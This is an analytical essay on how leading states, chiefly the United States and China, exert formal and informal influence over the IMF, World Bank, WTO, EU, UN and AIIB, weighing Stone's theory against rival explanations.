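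These defeats show that the United States doesn't override the rules whenever it disagrees with a decision. But Congress required many of the earlier votes against loans, and an administration that has to oppose a loan may not care whether it passes. The Oman case is a better test because the Trump administration had pressed the World Bank in both terms to stop lending to China. Even so, we can't tell from an objection in the boardroom how hard the United States tried to stop the loan beforehand.

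A record of lost votes can also understate a state's influence. Under the Pelosi Amendment, the US Treasury decided to oppose 80 loans in 1992 and 21 in 1993, but the United States cast only 10 such votes in the next three years. Sanford and Fletcher attribute the drop to the banks, which had changed their procedures to meet the law's requirements even though the United States had lost nearly every vote. In 1996, for example, the Asian Development Bank's management postponed a project because its environmental assessment had been in circulation for only 119 days, less than the US Congress required.

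### Have these costs ever changed American conduct?

The best evidence that American officials have worried about other members' resentment comes from the 1978 review. Congressman Bill Young had introduced a bill requiring the United States to seek a human rights standard in the banks' charters. The officials who wrote the review warned that this would cause "great bitterness towards the U.S." They noted that other members already resented American pressure over human rights but were not actively opposing it. The review was confidential, so the officials had little reason to exaggerate their concern for other members' feelings.

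The officials feared the reaction to an open change in the written rules, but this concern about legitimacy didn't stop them from using informal influence. They were already "quietly encouraging" the banks' managers to lend more to countries with good human rights records, and had asked friendly governments to do the same.

The United States also softened its position on a World Bank loan to Chile in 1986. In July, a senior State Department official had called for a vote against the loan, but in November the United States abstained. Officials worried that voting no would help General Augusto Pinochet by stirring up Chilean nationalism. One official added that if the loan passed anyway, "it would make us appear impotent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Abstains on World Bank Loan to Chile*. This official was worried about a public defeat, which is different from worrying that other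 members would lose trust in the Bank.

The United States has also rejoined UNESCO because staying out had disadvantages. It left in the 1980s and returned in 2003, after the agency had made reforms. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that the United States also wanted international support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to keep China from gaining influence in its absence.

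None of these is a case in which the United States badly wanted an override, could have had one, and held back because other members would have trusted it less. Such cases may exist, but they would be hard to find, because when an American official decides not to ask for an exception, the IMF makes an ordinary loan. Researchers would need internal documents like the 1978 review about the cases in which the United States had the most at stake.

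### The leading state leaves

In February 2025 President Trump ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council. According to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026), the administration accused the council of bias and of being lenient toward repressive governments. Trump also ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization the United States belonged to. On January 7, 2026, the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN.

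The United States has also left the WHO and is due to leave UNESCO for a third time at the end of 2026. In September 2026 it withdrew from a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*).

The January list is less sweeping than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of them on the list, among them the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, funds and coalitions. Some of the UN bodies, such as the UN University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership in them to give up.

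The United States stayed in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the IMF and the World Bank. At the World Bank, it has the most votes and an outsized role in choosing the president. This fits the idea that a leading state stays where it can get its way and leaves where it can't. But the administration chose to leave the main UN bodies on climate change and women's rights, and it might have done so however much influence it had there.

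The IMF and the World Bank help separate these explanations, because the administration disliked some of their work as well. Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, called for leaving both, and one of its authors became the White House budget director. The Observer reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent committed the United States to staying, but linked this to a demand that they drop themes such as climate and gender. The United States therefore stayed in two organizations it could influence even though it objected to what they did, which supports the explanation based on control.

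Research on withdrawals in general gives this explanation less support. If strict rules drove states away, organizations with strong enforcement powers should lose more members, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such link. They did find that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining or their preferences have moved away from those of other members. These findings cover all countries, though, and a leading state may behave differently from an average one.

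A leading state can also leave because it comes to value cooperation less, even if it has found no better alternative. In the worked example, if it valued ordinary cooperation at 2 instead of 5, membership would be worth 4 instead of 7 when *c* is 80. This would affect its decision as much as an improvement of 3 in its outside option. A new president who sees little value in multilateral cooperation could therefore make an organization unworkable even if its rules and members had not changed.

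### Threats to leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report one estimate that governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave multilateral institutions. A threat can be useful even if the state would rather stay. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It won lower costs for itself, particularly relative to China, and canceled the withdrawal before it took effect. After Trump's threats against NATO that year, the allies increased their military spending faster. A dissatisfied state can also stay and obstruct an institution's work, as the United States has by delaying payments to UN bodies and blocking appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court.

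Other members have good reason to take a powerful state's threat to leave seriously. When such a state leaves, others become more likely to follow. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, for example, and eight more countries had left by the end of 2017. They may have been following Britain or may have shared its complaints. An organization is also more likely to collapse when founding members leave, and the United States is a founding member of the IMF.

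Still, the remaining members sometimes cooperate more easily after a dissatisfied state leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the WHO's members might not have agreed on a broad pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. But it would be harder for the IMF to operate without its largest contributor.

### Keeping the United States in the IMF

Bessent's demands were mostly about the IMF's everyday work, not exceptions for particular borrowers. He wanted the Fund to focus less on climate and gender and to criticize countries with large trade surpluses. GlobalCapital's *Caught between the titans* quotes him as saying that it needed to "call out countries like China". In the worked example's terms, the United States was asking for a better deal in ordinary periods.

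The IMF has survived so far. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, written for the annual meetings of the Fund and the World Bank, called the meetings an important opportunity to work with partners. But GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) asked in October what the Fund had given up to survive.

It is hard to establish what, if anything, the IMF conceded to the United States. The appointment of Bessent's chief of staff as first deputy in 2025 followed the usual convention, so it is weak evidence of a concession. In September 2026 the Executive Board completed reviews of how the IMF monitors economies and how it designs loan programs. McIntire (2026), in *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro*, writes that the board is also said to be studying an evaluation of the IMF's work on climate change and a plan about its mandate.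 These subjects overlap with Bessent's complaints, but the IMF reviews its policies regularly, and the timing doesn't show that American pressure affected the results.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a conference paper, notes that organizations often adapt to accommodate a state threatening to leave, so concessions would not be unusual. Without being asked, IMF staff might also drop work they expect the United States to dislike. To tell whether the Fund made a concession, we would need to know what the other members wanted. Many may have agreed that it should concentrate on financial stability. But if most valued its climate work, they would be making concessions on everyday policy to keep the United States as a member, even in a year without any overrides.

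## Does the theory hold beyond the IMF, and do rival explanations do better?

The IMF suits Stone's theory unusually well. Its staff negotiate loans in private, one member is far stronger than the rest, and the large shareholders broadly agree on what the Fund is for. By contrast, the World Trade Organization (WTO) gave its disputes to judges, the European Union has several strong members, and the UN Security Council gives vetoes to rivals of the United States.

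### A court that the United States could not steer

Stone expects a leading state to find interference expensive when judges make the decisions. The WTO is the best place to test this, because its members built an unusually strong system for settling disputes:

1. A government that thinks another member has broken a trade agreement asks it for consultations.
2. If these fail, it asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel of experts. The accused government can block the first request but not the second.
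3. The panel reports on whether the disputed policy breaks the rules.
4. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. When this body worked, it had seven members, and three of them heard each case.
5. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the ruling unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. This is the "negative consensus" rule.
6. If the loser doesn't change its policy, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it.

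Before 1995, a losing government could block a ruling by objecting to it. The negative consensus rule then took that power away from every government, including the United States.

The United States then lost some important cases. In 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against its steel tariffs, the EU prepared to retaliate, and President George W. Bush lifted them within weeks. After losing to Brazil over cotton subsidies, the United States eventually paid $300 million to end the dispute. In other cases it has delayed complying. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), from the Office of the US Trade Representative, includes another status report on a steel dispute with Japan that the United States lost in 2001. In all these cases the United States was responding to a ruling it disliked, whereas at the IMF it can often influence a decision before the board makes it.

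### How the United States disabled the Appellate Body

Appointing a member of the WTO's Appellate Body requires ordinary consensus, so a single government can block it. In 2016 the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. It has blocked all new appointments since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. By December 11, 2019, only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal, and all seven seats are now empty.

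A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body that can't hear the case. The appeal stops the members from adopting the panel's report, so the ruling has no legal force. The United States itself did this in February 2026, after a panel ruled against some of its tax credits (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Other governments can do the same, as Indonesia did in 2022 after losing a case to the EU over nickel exports.

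On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the seats on its Appellate Body. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), this was the group's 102nd attempt. The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created obligations that members never agreed to. It said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. At the same meeting, it blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but the United States could appeal any ruling it loses.

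Members are discussing reforms, but the United States is skeptical. In April USTR said members would first have to consider whether a reformed system was possible at all.

### Does this refute Stone's prediction?

The American campaign supports Stone's narrow claim that courts are hard to influence quietly. If the United States could have gotten the rulings it wanted by talking to a few officials, it would have had little reason to shut the court down.

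The WTO case fits the rest of the theory less well. Stone describes informal, temporary control during an emergency, whereas the United States used a formal right, in public, for almost a decade. The United States said in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) that its concerns had persisted across administrations. Colombia's group replies that WTO rules oblige members to fill vacancies as they arise. If the group is right, the United States has used a formal veto to override another written rule.

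Stone also thinks bad publicity is the main drawback of interfering. The United States has now had to refuse the same popular request more than a hundred times, and this has not changed its policy.

The theory's more general logic fits the WTO better. Stone argues that a leading state may disengage if interfering becomes too difficult. The WTO's founders made rulings very hard to influence, and the United States eventually stopped accepting them. But it stayed in the WTO and disabled only the part that constrained it. A choice between overriding the rules and acting outside them leaves out this option. A court protects weaker members only if the leading state can't block the appointment of judges.

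Some members have built a partial replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. The EU, China and Japan take part, but the United States doesn't. In Stone's theory, mainly the leading state has a good alternative to the ordinary procedures, but here the other members created one.

### France, Germany and the EU's deficit rules

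The EU's Stability and Growth Pact requires governments to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP. In 2003, the European Commission, the EU's executive, monitored deficits and recommended action, and finance ministers voted on each step toward a fine. Germany had pushed for the pact in the 1990s, but by 2003 both it and France were over the limit.

That November the Commission asked ministers to give France and Germany formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before sanctions. Only countries that used the euro could vote, and none could vote on its own case. The notice to Germany needed 40 of the 60 weighted votes held by the other 11 countries. France and Italy had 10 votes each, so together with any one other country they could block it. France and Germany supported each other, and both notices failed.

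The ministers then put the two procedures on hold, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled this decision because the ministers had not followed the required procedure, but it also held that they had no duty to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments rewrote the pact to allow more exceptions.

Blocking the notices was an exercise of formal power, since the votes explain the result. Only the decision to suspend the procedures went outside the rules, so the case is a weaker example of *informal* control. It does support Stone's view that a few large members share control of the EU, because neither France nor Germany could have escaped alone.

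Smaller members had less success. In February 2005 ministers gave Greece the kind of notice that France and Germany had avoided. The comparison is imperfect, because Greece's deficit was about twice the limit and the government had misreported its figures.

### The Security Council in 1999 and 2003

In early 1999 Yugoslav forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels and attacking civilians in the province of Kosovo. The United States and its NATO allies wanted to bomb Yugoslavia, but Russia and China could veto any UN Security Council resolution allowing it. NATO started bombing on March 24 without asking the Council to authorize it. Two days later the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian-backed demand that NATO stop.

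In 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain sought a Security Council resolution to support invading Iraq. France threatened a veto. Six elected members were undecided, including Chile, which was waiting to sign a trade agreement with the United States, and Mexico, which sent most of its exports there. Despite heavy American lobbying, the sponsors couldn't get the nine votes they needed. They withdrew the draft on March 17, and the invasion began three days later.

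Both cases are bypasses, and Stone's theory can explain them. An override was practically impossible because other permanent members could veto American proposals, and the United States had an excellent military alternative. But in Stone's theory, the other members also tolerate exceptions because they want to keep the leading state inside the organization. Russia and China had little reason to do this, because they would rather see the United States act without the Council's approval than grant that approval. The theory seems to depend on members who disagree about particular cases but value the leading state's participation.

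The United States returned to the Council after both wars. In June 1999 the Council authorized an international force in Kosovo, and in May 2003 it lifted economic sanctions on Iraq and recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers. Stone's argument that the United States finds force cheaper and more effective when it works with an international organization explains why it wanted the Council's help even after bypassing it.

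Stone's claims about weaker members get some support from the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russian-led organization that replaced the Soviet Union. According to Stone's summary of a study by Obydenkova and Libman, its members have to weigh the risk of offending Russia against the risk that signing a treaty will give Russia more informal influence over them. More democratic members signed fewer agreements. Among similarly democratic countries, those with better alternatives, such as their own energy supplies, signed more, because they could please Russia with less risk of becoming trapped.

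### Informal help for any government in trouble

Stone sees informality mainly as a concession to powerful states. Kleine (2013) argues in *Informal Governance in the European Union* that EU governments bend the rules for any member that faces unexpected trouble at home.

In 2007, for example, the European Commission proposed to define wine as a product made from grapes. Producers of Ebbelwoi, an apple wine from the German state of Hesse, would have had to rename their drink, and they protested during a state election campaign. The other governments could have outvoted Germany, but they referred the proposal to an informal committee, which accepted the German complaint and asked for nothing in return.

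Kleine argues that nobody can predict which group a new law will hurt. If a government under sudden pressure defies the law, others start to doubt that members will keep their promises, which hurts everyone, so the members prefer to make an exception for that government. They leave this practice unwritten because a written right to exceptions would encourage every interest group to demand one.

Governments could abuse this by exaggerating their problems. Kleine argues that governments let the country holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency judge whether a complaint is genuine. The other governments trust its judgment only if it has nothing to gain from the exception. If it would benefit, the decision can wait for the next presidency.

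The theory predicts that a small member with an unexpected problem will get the same help as a large one, whereas Stone expects help to depend on power. In Stone's summary, Kleine found no evidence that it depended on members' material resources. This is good evidence against a purely power-based account of everyday EU lawmaking. (The Ebbelwoi case by itself can't distinguish the theories, because Germany is the EU's largest member.)

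Kleine also proposes a test that compares policy areas. Farm policy is predictably sensitive for large members, so Kleine reads Stone as predicting many informal deals there. Kleine predicts few, because farm policy already protects farmers from unexpected losses. Kleine reports that informal practices become less common where domestic pressure is easier to predict. But Stone expects informality where the leading state's interests are volatile, so a predictably sensitive policy is not an ideal test. Kleine's study also leaves out foreign policy and the euro, where large members may have the most at stake.

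Stone replies that Kleine studied routine laws with fairly low stakes, and that power matters more in cases such as the euro-area bailouts. The two theories may therefore describe different kinds of decisions. Stone's account has trouble explaining the routine ones, because it treats rule-bending as a rare exception for strong states, while governments bend rules for one another every week.

Weak states have also used informal influence. In another study that Stone summarizes, Morrison found that in the 1980s, developing countries with seats on the World Bank's board received more money from its fund for poor countries. The advantage disappeared after the Bank tied these funds to staff ratings of each country's performance. The United States and other donors had used their own informal influence to push for this reform, by linking their contributions to it.

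### Several large shareholders as joint employers

Copelovitch (2008), in *Master or Servant*, treats the IMF's five largest shareholders as a "collective principal", meaning that the staff work for all five together. The five have the most control when they care strongly about a borrower and agree on what to do, and staff have more freedom otherwise.

Suppose the United States wants a generous loan for a country that matters little to the other four. Stone expects them to give way if the American stake is high enough. In Copelovitch's account, they might give way if they expect a favor in return, but they might also insist on a smaller loan. In 1997, for instance, Japan favored a generous rescue of Thailand, where Japanese banks had lent heavily, but the other four, including the United States, were less enthusiastic.

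Copelovitch examined 197 loans to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003. One measure of disagreement was how unevenly the five countries' banks had lent to a borrower. If the banks had lent $10 billion in total, the measure would be 0 if each country's banks had lent $2 billion, and about 224 percent, the maximum, if one country's banks had lent it all.

IMF loans were smaller when the five countries' lending to the borrower was more uneven, but only when their total lending was at or above the median. This suggests that governments with less at stake limited what the most interested government could get. By contrast, more uneven political ties, measured by UN votes, went with larger loans when the five were fairly close to the borrower on average. Copelovitch interprets this as governments trading favors to help their allies.

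The result for bank lending is evidence against complete American control, and it fits the records of individual crises, in which several large shareholders influenced the outcome. But Copelovitch did not firmly predict whether disagreement would make loans larger or smaller, so either result would have fit the theory. The UN measure is also weak because the five countries tend to be close to the same borrowers, and Copelovitch found their scores too closely correlated to test each country's separately.

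The evidence for staff freedom is indirect. When the five had little at stake, disagreement among them had no clear effect on loan size, and Copelovitch infers that staff had more say in those cases. Testing this directly would require evidence of what the staff wanted.

### Staff with authority and a culture of their own

In models where officials try to get their proposals approved, the officials respond to governments. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore go further in *Rules for the World* (2004), arguing that international organizations are "authorities in their own right". Governments defer to the staff's expertise, which lets the staff decide what counts as a problem. Stone reads Barnett and Finnemore as saying that staff sincerely want to solve problems, but respond to failure by defining those problems more broadly. For example, if a budget cut fails to end a crisis, staff may decide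 that the country also has to reform its banks and courts.

This predicts that loan conditions will spread into new policy areas after failures, whether or not the leading state wants them to. They did spread, and the share of IMF lending with substantial conditions rose from about 26 percent in the 1970s to 66 percent by the end of the 1980s. A 1998 program for Ukraine had 227 conditions of the strictest kinds. However, the United States had originally insisted on conditions over the other members' objections, so it isn't clear that the staff caused their growth.

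Stone studied which countries got broader loan conditions from the IMF between 1992 and 2002. US influence narrowed the range of policies a program covered, but only in vulnerable countries that received a lot of American aid. Elsewhere the Fund had wide discretion and adjusted its conditions to local circumstances. This supports Stone's account of the exceptional cases in which the US intervenes. The evidence on ordinary loans also fits Barnett and Finnemore's account, because staff who sincerely wanted to solve each country's problems would adjust conditions in the same way.

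The IMF's change in attitude to capital controls, which limit the movement of money across borders, is better evidence that staff culture matters. Chwieroth found that the Fund's position followed opinion in leading economics departments by about ten years, roughly the time newly trained economists needed to reach senior posts. Stone's theory does not predict that delay. But it makes few predictions about what staff believe in ordinary times, so the finding fills a gap in the theory more than it contradicts it.

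### Private banks behind the state

If the United States gets the IMF to make a large loan, it may be serving American banks rather than its own strategic interests. An IMF loan can help a country repay foreign banks, which makes lending to such countries safer. *Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund* (Broz and Hawes, 2006) found that members of the US Congress were more likely to support increasing the Fund's resources if they had received larger campaign contributions from banks that specialize in international lending. Banks may give more to politicians who already agree with them, so this doesn't prove that the money changed votes.

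On this view, the IMF should lend more to a country that owes American banks a lot, even if it matters little to American foreign policy. Broz and Hawes found only modest support for the idea that IMF loans reflect the interests of large international banks. Copelovitch found that loans were larger when American banks had a larger share of the five countries' lending to the borrower, even after accounting for UN votes. The same was true of German and French banks. But loans didn't have fewer conditions when American banks had a larger share.

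These results are hard to interpret because a government may rescue banks to protect its own economy, even if no bank lobbies it. In 1997, finance ministries and central banks eventually pressed their countries' banks to keep lending to South Korea when the banks had been trying to pull out. This counts against the idea that governments simply do what each bank wants, although the banks as a group were probably better off because they acted together.

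## How does China seek influence inside multilateral institutions?

China has the world's second-largest economy but only about 6 percent of the votes at the IMF, and it lacks the informal advantages that the United States has there. Its case shows how a rising state seeks influence without those advantages.

The political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector argue that China's approach to multilateral cooperation varies by issue, depending on how well it could do if cooperation failed. If it would do badly, it *invests*, helping to pay for and run the arrangement. If it would do well enough, it can *accept* the arrangement and leave most of the work to the established powers. But if the others can't succeed without China, it can *hold up* cooperation by refusing to contribute until it gets better terms.

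A later book by Kastner and the same co-authors (2020) applies this to four cases. In Central Asia, China moved from accepting to investing. It mostly accepted the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but invested in the effort to restrain North Korea. It went from holding up climate negotiations to investing in them, and from accepting the rules of global finance to holding up cooperation.

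At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, China resisted outside checks on its emissions. Five years later it announced targets jointly with the United States, which helped produce the Paris Agreement. The climate case is easy to recognize, but a researcher who already knows how China behaved may judge its outside option to fit that behavior. Stone's idea of high stakes carries the same risk of circular reasoning.

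### Votes, and leverage without votes

In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to raise China's share of the votes from just under 4 percent to about 6. The increase took effect only in 2016, because it needed the approval of the US Congress. China's share is still low compared with its share of world output, which is roughly 17 percent at market exchange rates. The 2023 quota increase would not change this, since it raises every member's quota by the same proportion.

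China has gained one informal privilege at the IMF, a deputy managing director post that no written rule reserves for it. The Fund created the extra post in 2011 and gave it to Zhu Min, a Chinese central banker. Two more Chinese officials, Zhang Tao and Li Bo, followed him.

A capital increase agreed in April 2018 raised China's voting share at the World Bank from 4.45 to 5.71 percent. The American share fell from 15.98 to 15.87 percent, which was still enough to block changes to the Bank's charter.

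Shares this small buy little influence over ordinary loans. By the formula that Malis and colleagues use, a project needs support from 47 percent of the other members' votes if a state with 6 percent backs it, and 53 percent if that state opposes it. (The model assumes a single leading state, so this is only a rough guide to China's position.)

China has more leverage as a creditor. When a country can't pay its debts, the IMF normally waits to lend until the country's creditor governments promise debt relief. Sri Lanka reached a preliminary agreement with IMF staff on a $2.9 billion loan in September 2022. India, another creditor, gave its assurances in January 2023. China's Export-Import Bank first offered terms that fell short of what the Fund needed, and sent an acceptable letter only in March. The board approved the loan two weeks later.

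This is hold-up in Kastner and colleagues' sense, and it required no votes. China was also arguing at the time that the World Bank and other development banks should share the losses on poor countries' debts, which the banks refused to do. But some of the delay may have come from disagreements among Chinese lenders and ministries, so it doesn't prove a deliberate strategy.

### Posts and money at the United Nations

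China is in a stronger position where each country has one vote. In 2019 its vice minister of agriculture, Qu Dongyu, won the election to lead the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with 108 of 191 votes, against 71 for the French candidate. A candidate from Cameroon had withdrawn earlier that year, after China canceled about $78 million of Cameroon's debt. Critics suspected a deal because of the timing, but China often cancels old interest-free loans to African governments, and Qu won with 12 more votes than he needed for a majority.

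For a time after that election, Chinese citizens led four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies. This worried the United States, which campaigned against the Chinese candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2020. The candidate from Singapore won by 55 votes to 28. By 2023 only the Food and Agriculture Organization still had a Chinese head.

The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Wu Hongbo, who ran the UN's department of economic and social affairs until 2017, later said on Chinese television that he had the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa removed from a UN meeting. He said a Chinese diplomat had to defend China's interests in such matters. Such public statements are rare, though officials of other nationalities may also favor their own governments.

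Governments can also pay for their young citizens to work at UN agencies for a few years as "junior professional officers", and some recruits stay and rise. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands did this long before China, which now funds such posts through its scholarship council. Chinese citizens still made up only a little over 1 percent of UN staff in the early 2020s, though China's share of the UN's regular budget has risen from about 3 percent in 2010 to 20 percent.

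China can direct its voluntary contributions more closely than its budget dues, which gives it a say over what an agency does without a vote by the other members. In 2016 it set up a ten-year, $200 million trust fund at the UN for peace and development projects. In August 2026 its parliament agreed to fund some development programs of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments. According to IPU (2026), these programs will focus on training in developing countries. Earmarking contributions is common, and Western donors earmark far larger sums.

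### Official phrases in UN texts

Chinese diplomats also try to get their government's slogans into resolutions. In March 2017 a Security Council resolution on Afghanistan referred to a "community of shared future for mankind", a phrase associated with President Xi Jinping, and welcomed the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of infrastructure lending abroad. Two years later the United States objected to mentioning the Belt and Road, and the Council renewed the UN mission in Afghanistan with a resolution that left it out.

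In 2018 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a Chinese resolution on "mutually beneficial cooperation" by 28 votes to 1, with 17 abstentions and only the United States opposed. A similar Chinese resolution passed in 2020 by 23 votes to 16, with 8 abstentions, apparently because other governments had begun to take the language seriously.

Slogans in resolutions are not binding, but diplomats routinely reuse wording that states have already agreed on, so a phrase that passes once is easier to include again. China prefers to describe human rights as a matter for dialogue between governments. Repeating such wording could make criticism of a particular country look like a breach of good practice. It is hard to show that any decision has depended on such wording.

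### The *Doing Business* affair

The best-documented case of staff bending the rules for China involved the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. After the Bank found irregular data in two editions, it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

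In 2017 the Bank was negotiating the capital increase that later raised China's voting share. Chinese officials complained repeatedly to its president, Jim Yong Kim, that 78th place did not reflect their country's reforms. That October the draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th. Its score had improved, but its neighbors in the ranking had improved more. The investigators describe three attempts to fix this:

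1. Kim's aides had staff simulate adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have moved China up to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons.
2. Staff considered using only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average. This would also have helped other countries with two cities in the data.
3. A few managers looked for data points that were open to argument and changed three of them, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, and it returned to 78th place.

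The investigators found no proof that Kim ordered improper changes. They thought his aides had probably acted on what they believed he wanted. They described Georgieva as more directly involved, and reported that she thanked a senior director for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

Georgieva, who has led the IMF since 2019, rejected this account. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement disagreeing "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. The senior director, Shanta Devarajan, said publicly that Georgieva had not pressured him. In October 2021 the IMF's Executive Board found that the evidence did not conclusively show that Georgieva had acted improperly, and kept her in the job. The dispute is about who was responsible for the three changes, which the Bank's earlier review had confirmed.

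China's part in the affair is less clear than the headlines suggested. The investigators wrote that they did not mean to imply that Chinese officials acted improperly, since many governments took a legitimate interest in their rankings. Staff also altered Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition so that the country overtook Jordan on the list of most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on reforms. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer saw the episode as confirming the warning he gave as the Bank's chief economist that the rankings were too easy to manipulate.

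The case resembles the anticipation that Malis and colleagues describe, although China had less than 5 percent of the votes. Bank officials wanted a capital increase and needed the goodwill of China, a large contributor, which they could please with a few changes that outsiders were unlikely to notice. After the investigators reported, the Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* altogether, according to the Press Herald.

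### A bank of its own

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the IMF reform was stuck in Congress. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, Germany and France, which joined despite American objections. It now has about 110 members, but the United States and Japan have not joined.

China holds about 26.5 percent of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), more than three times the share of India, the second-largest shareholder. Amending the bank's charter, raising its capital and electing its president all need three quarters of the votes, so China can block any of them alone. The United States can likewise block amendments to the IMF's Articles, though by a smaller margin. Both of the AIIB's presidents, Jin Liqun and, since January 2026, Zou Jiayi, have been Chinese.

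An ordinary loan from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank needs only a majority of the votes cast. By Malis and colleagues' formula, a project needs 32 percent of the other members' votes if China backs it and 68 percent if China opposes it. The directors do not live in Beijing, where the bank is based, and since 2019 the president has been able to approve some projects without them, although a director can ask for the board to decide. In Stone's terms, this is executive delegation, which makes informal influence easier.

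Yet the AIIB's lending doesn't closely follow Chinese foreign policy. Its largest borrower is India, which has a disputed border with China and refuses to join the Belt and Road Initiative. Three of its first four loans, in 2016, went to projects co-financed by the World Bank or other established lenders, which applied their own standards. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB put its business in Russia and Belarus on hold, even though Russia is a founding member of the bank and a close partner of China.

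The AIIB had a financial reason to be cautious, because it borrows on international markets and needs a high credit rating to do so cheaply. China also has little reason to bend the bank's rules for politically useful loans, since its large state banks can make them without outside approval.

In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the AIIB's Canadian director of communications, resigned and left China. He said Communist Party members dominated the bank and operated like a secret police force. Canada froze its dealings with the AIIB the same day. The bank called the allegations baseless, and an internal review the next month found no evidence of undue influence over its decisions. Canada extended the freeze indefinitely that December.

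Neither side's account is conclusive. Pickard worked in communications and did not publicly identify any loan that the party had changed. The bank's own lawyers led its review, so it was not independent. An informal party network among Chinese staff could also affect appointments and access to information without affecting the lending figures.

### Swap lines and rescue loans

Since the 2008 crisis, China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, has built a network of swap lines, officially to promote trade in China's currency. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks and colleagues, 2023) found that governments in financial trouble increasingly use these lines for rescues, and counted more than $170 billion of such support through 2021. Chinese state-owned banks and companies supplied another $70 billion in rescue loans. Central Banking's *PBoC swap lines now key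 international bailout tool* lists Argentina, Pakistan, Mongolia and Egypt among the main recipients.

Drawing on a swap line with China can make a country look safer than it is. Suppose a central bank has $4 billion of reserves and draws renminbi worth $3 billion. It can now report gross reserves of $7 billion, but it owes $3 billion of that to China. Horn and colleagues find that most countries that drew on these lines had little cash relative to their debts.

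Boston University's *PBOC Swap Lines and the IMF in the Global Financial Architecture* puts the amount provided through the program at just over $38 billion, to 13 central banks, out of $448 billion available to 40. The $170 billion total in *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* is higher, probably in large part because it includes repeated rollovers. If a country borrows $5 billion for a year and renews the loan three times, this adds $20 billion to the total, although the country never owes more than $5 billion.

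Comparisons of China's lending with the IMF's vary as widely. Horn and colleagues estimate that China's rescue lending equaled more than 20 percent of total IMF lending over a decade. The Business Standard's *China lent heavily to developing nations* reports $185 billion of Chinese support between 2016 and 2021, compared with $144 billion from the IMF, but notes that exact comparisons are difficult. Even by the lower estimates, China is an important alternative to the IMF for some borrowers.

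Horn and colleagues also find that China discloses little about the loans, charges fairly high interest rates and lends almost entirely to countries that borrowed under the Belt and Road Initiative. Chinese banks had lent heavily to those countries and would have lost money if the countries defaulted. McDowell's explanation of direct American lending, that a government rescues foreign borrowers to protect its own banks, therefore fits much of China's lending too.

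These rescues bypass the IMF, but they also weaken its bargaining position with borrowers, which worried the United States in Argentina's case. China offers only a limited alternative to the IMF, because its support often postpones a crisis without reducing the debt. Pakistan and Sri Lanka both borrowed from China and later went to the IMF.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

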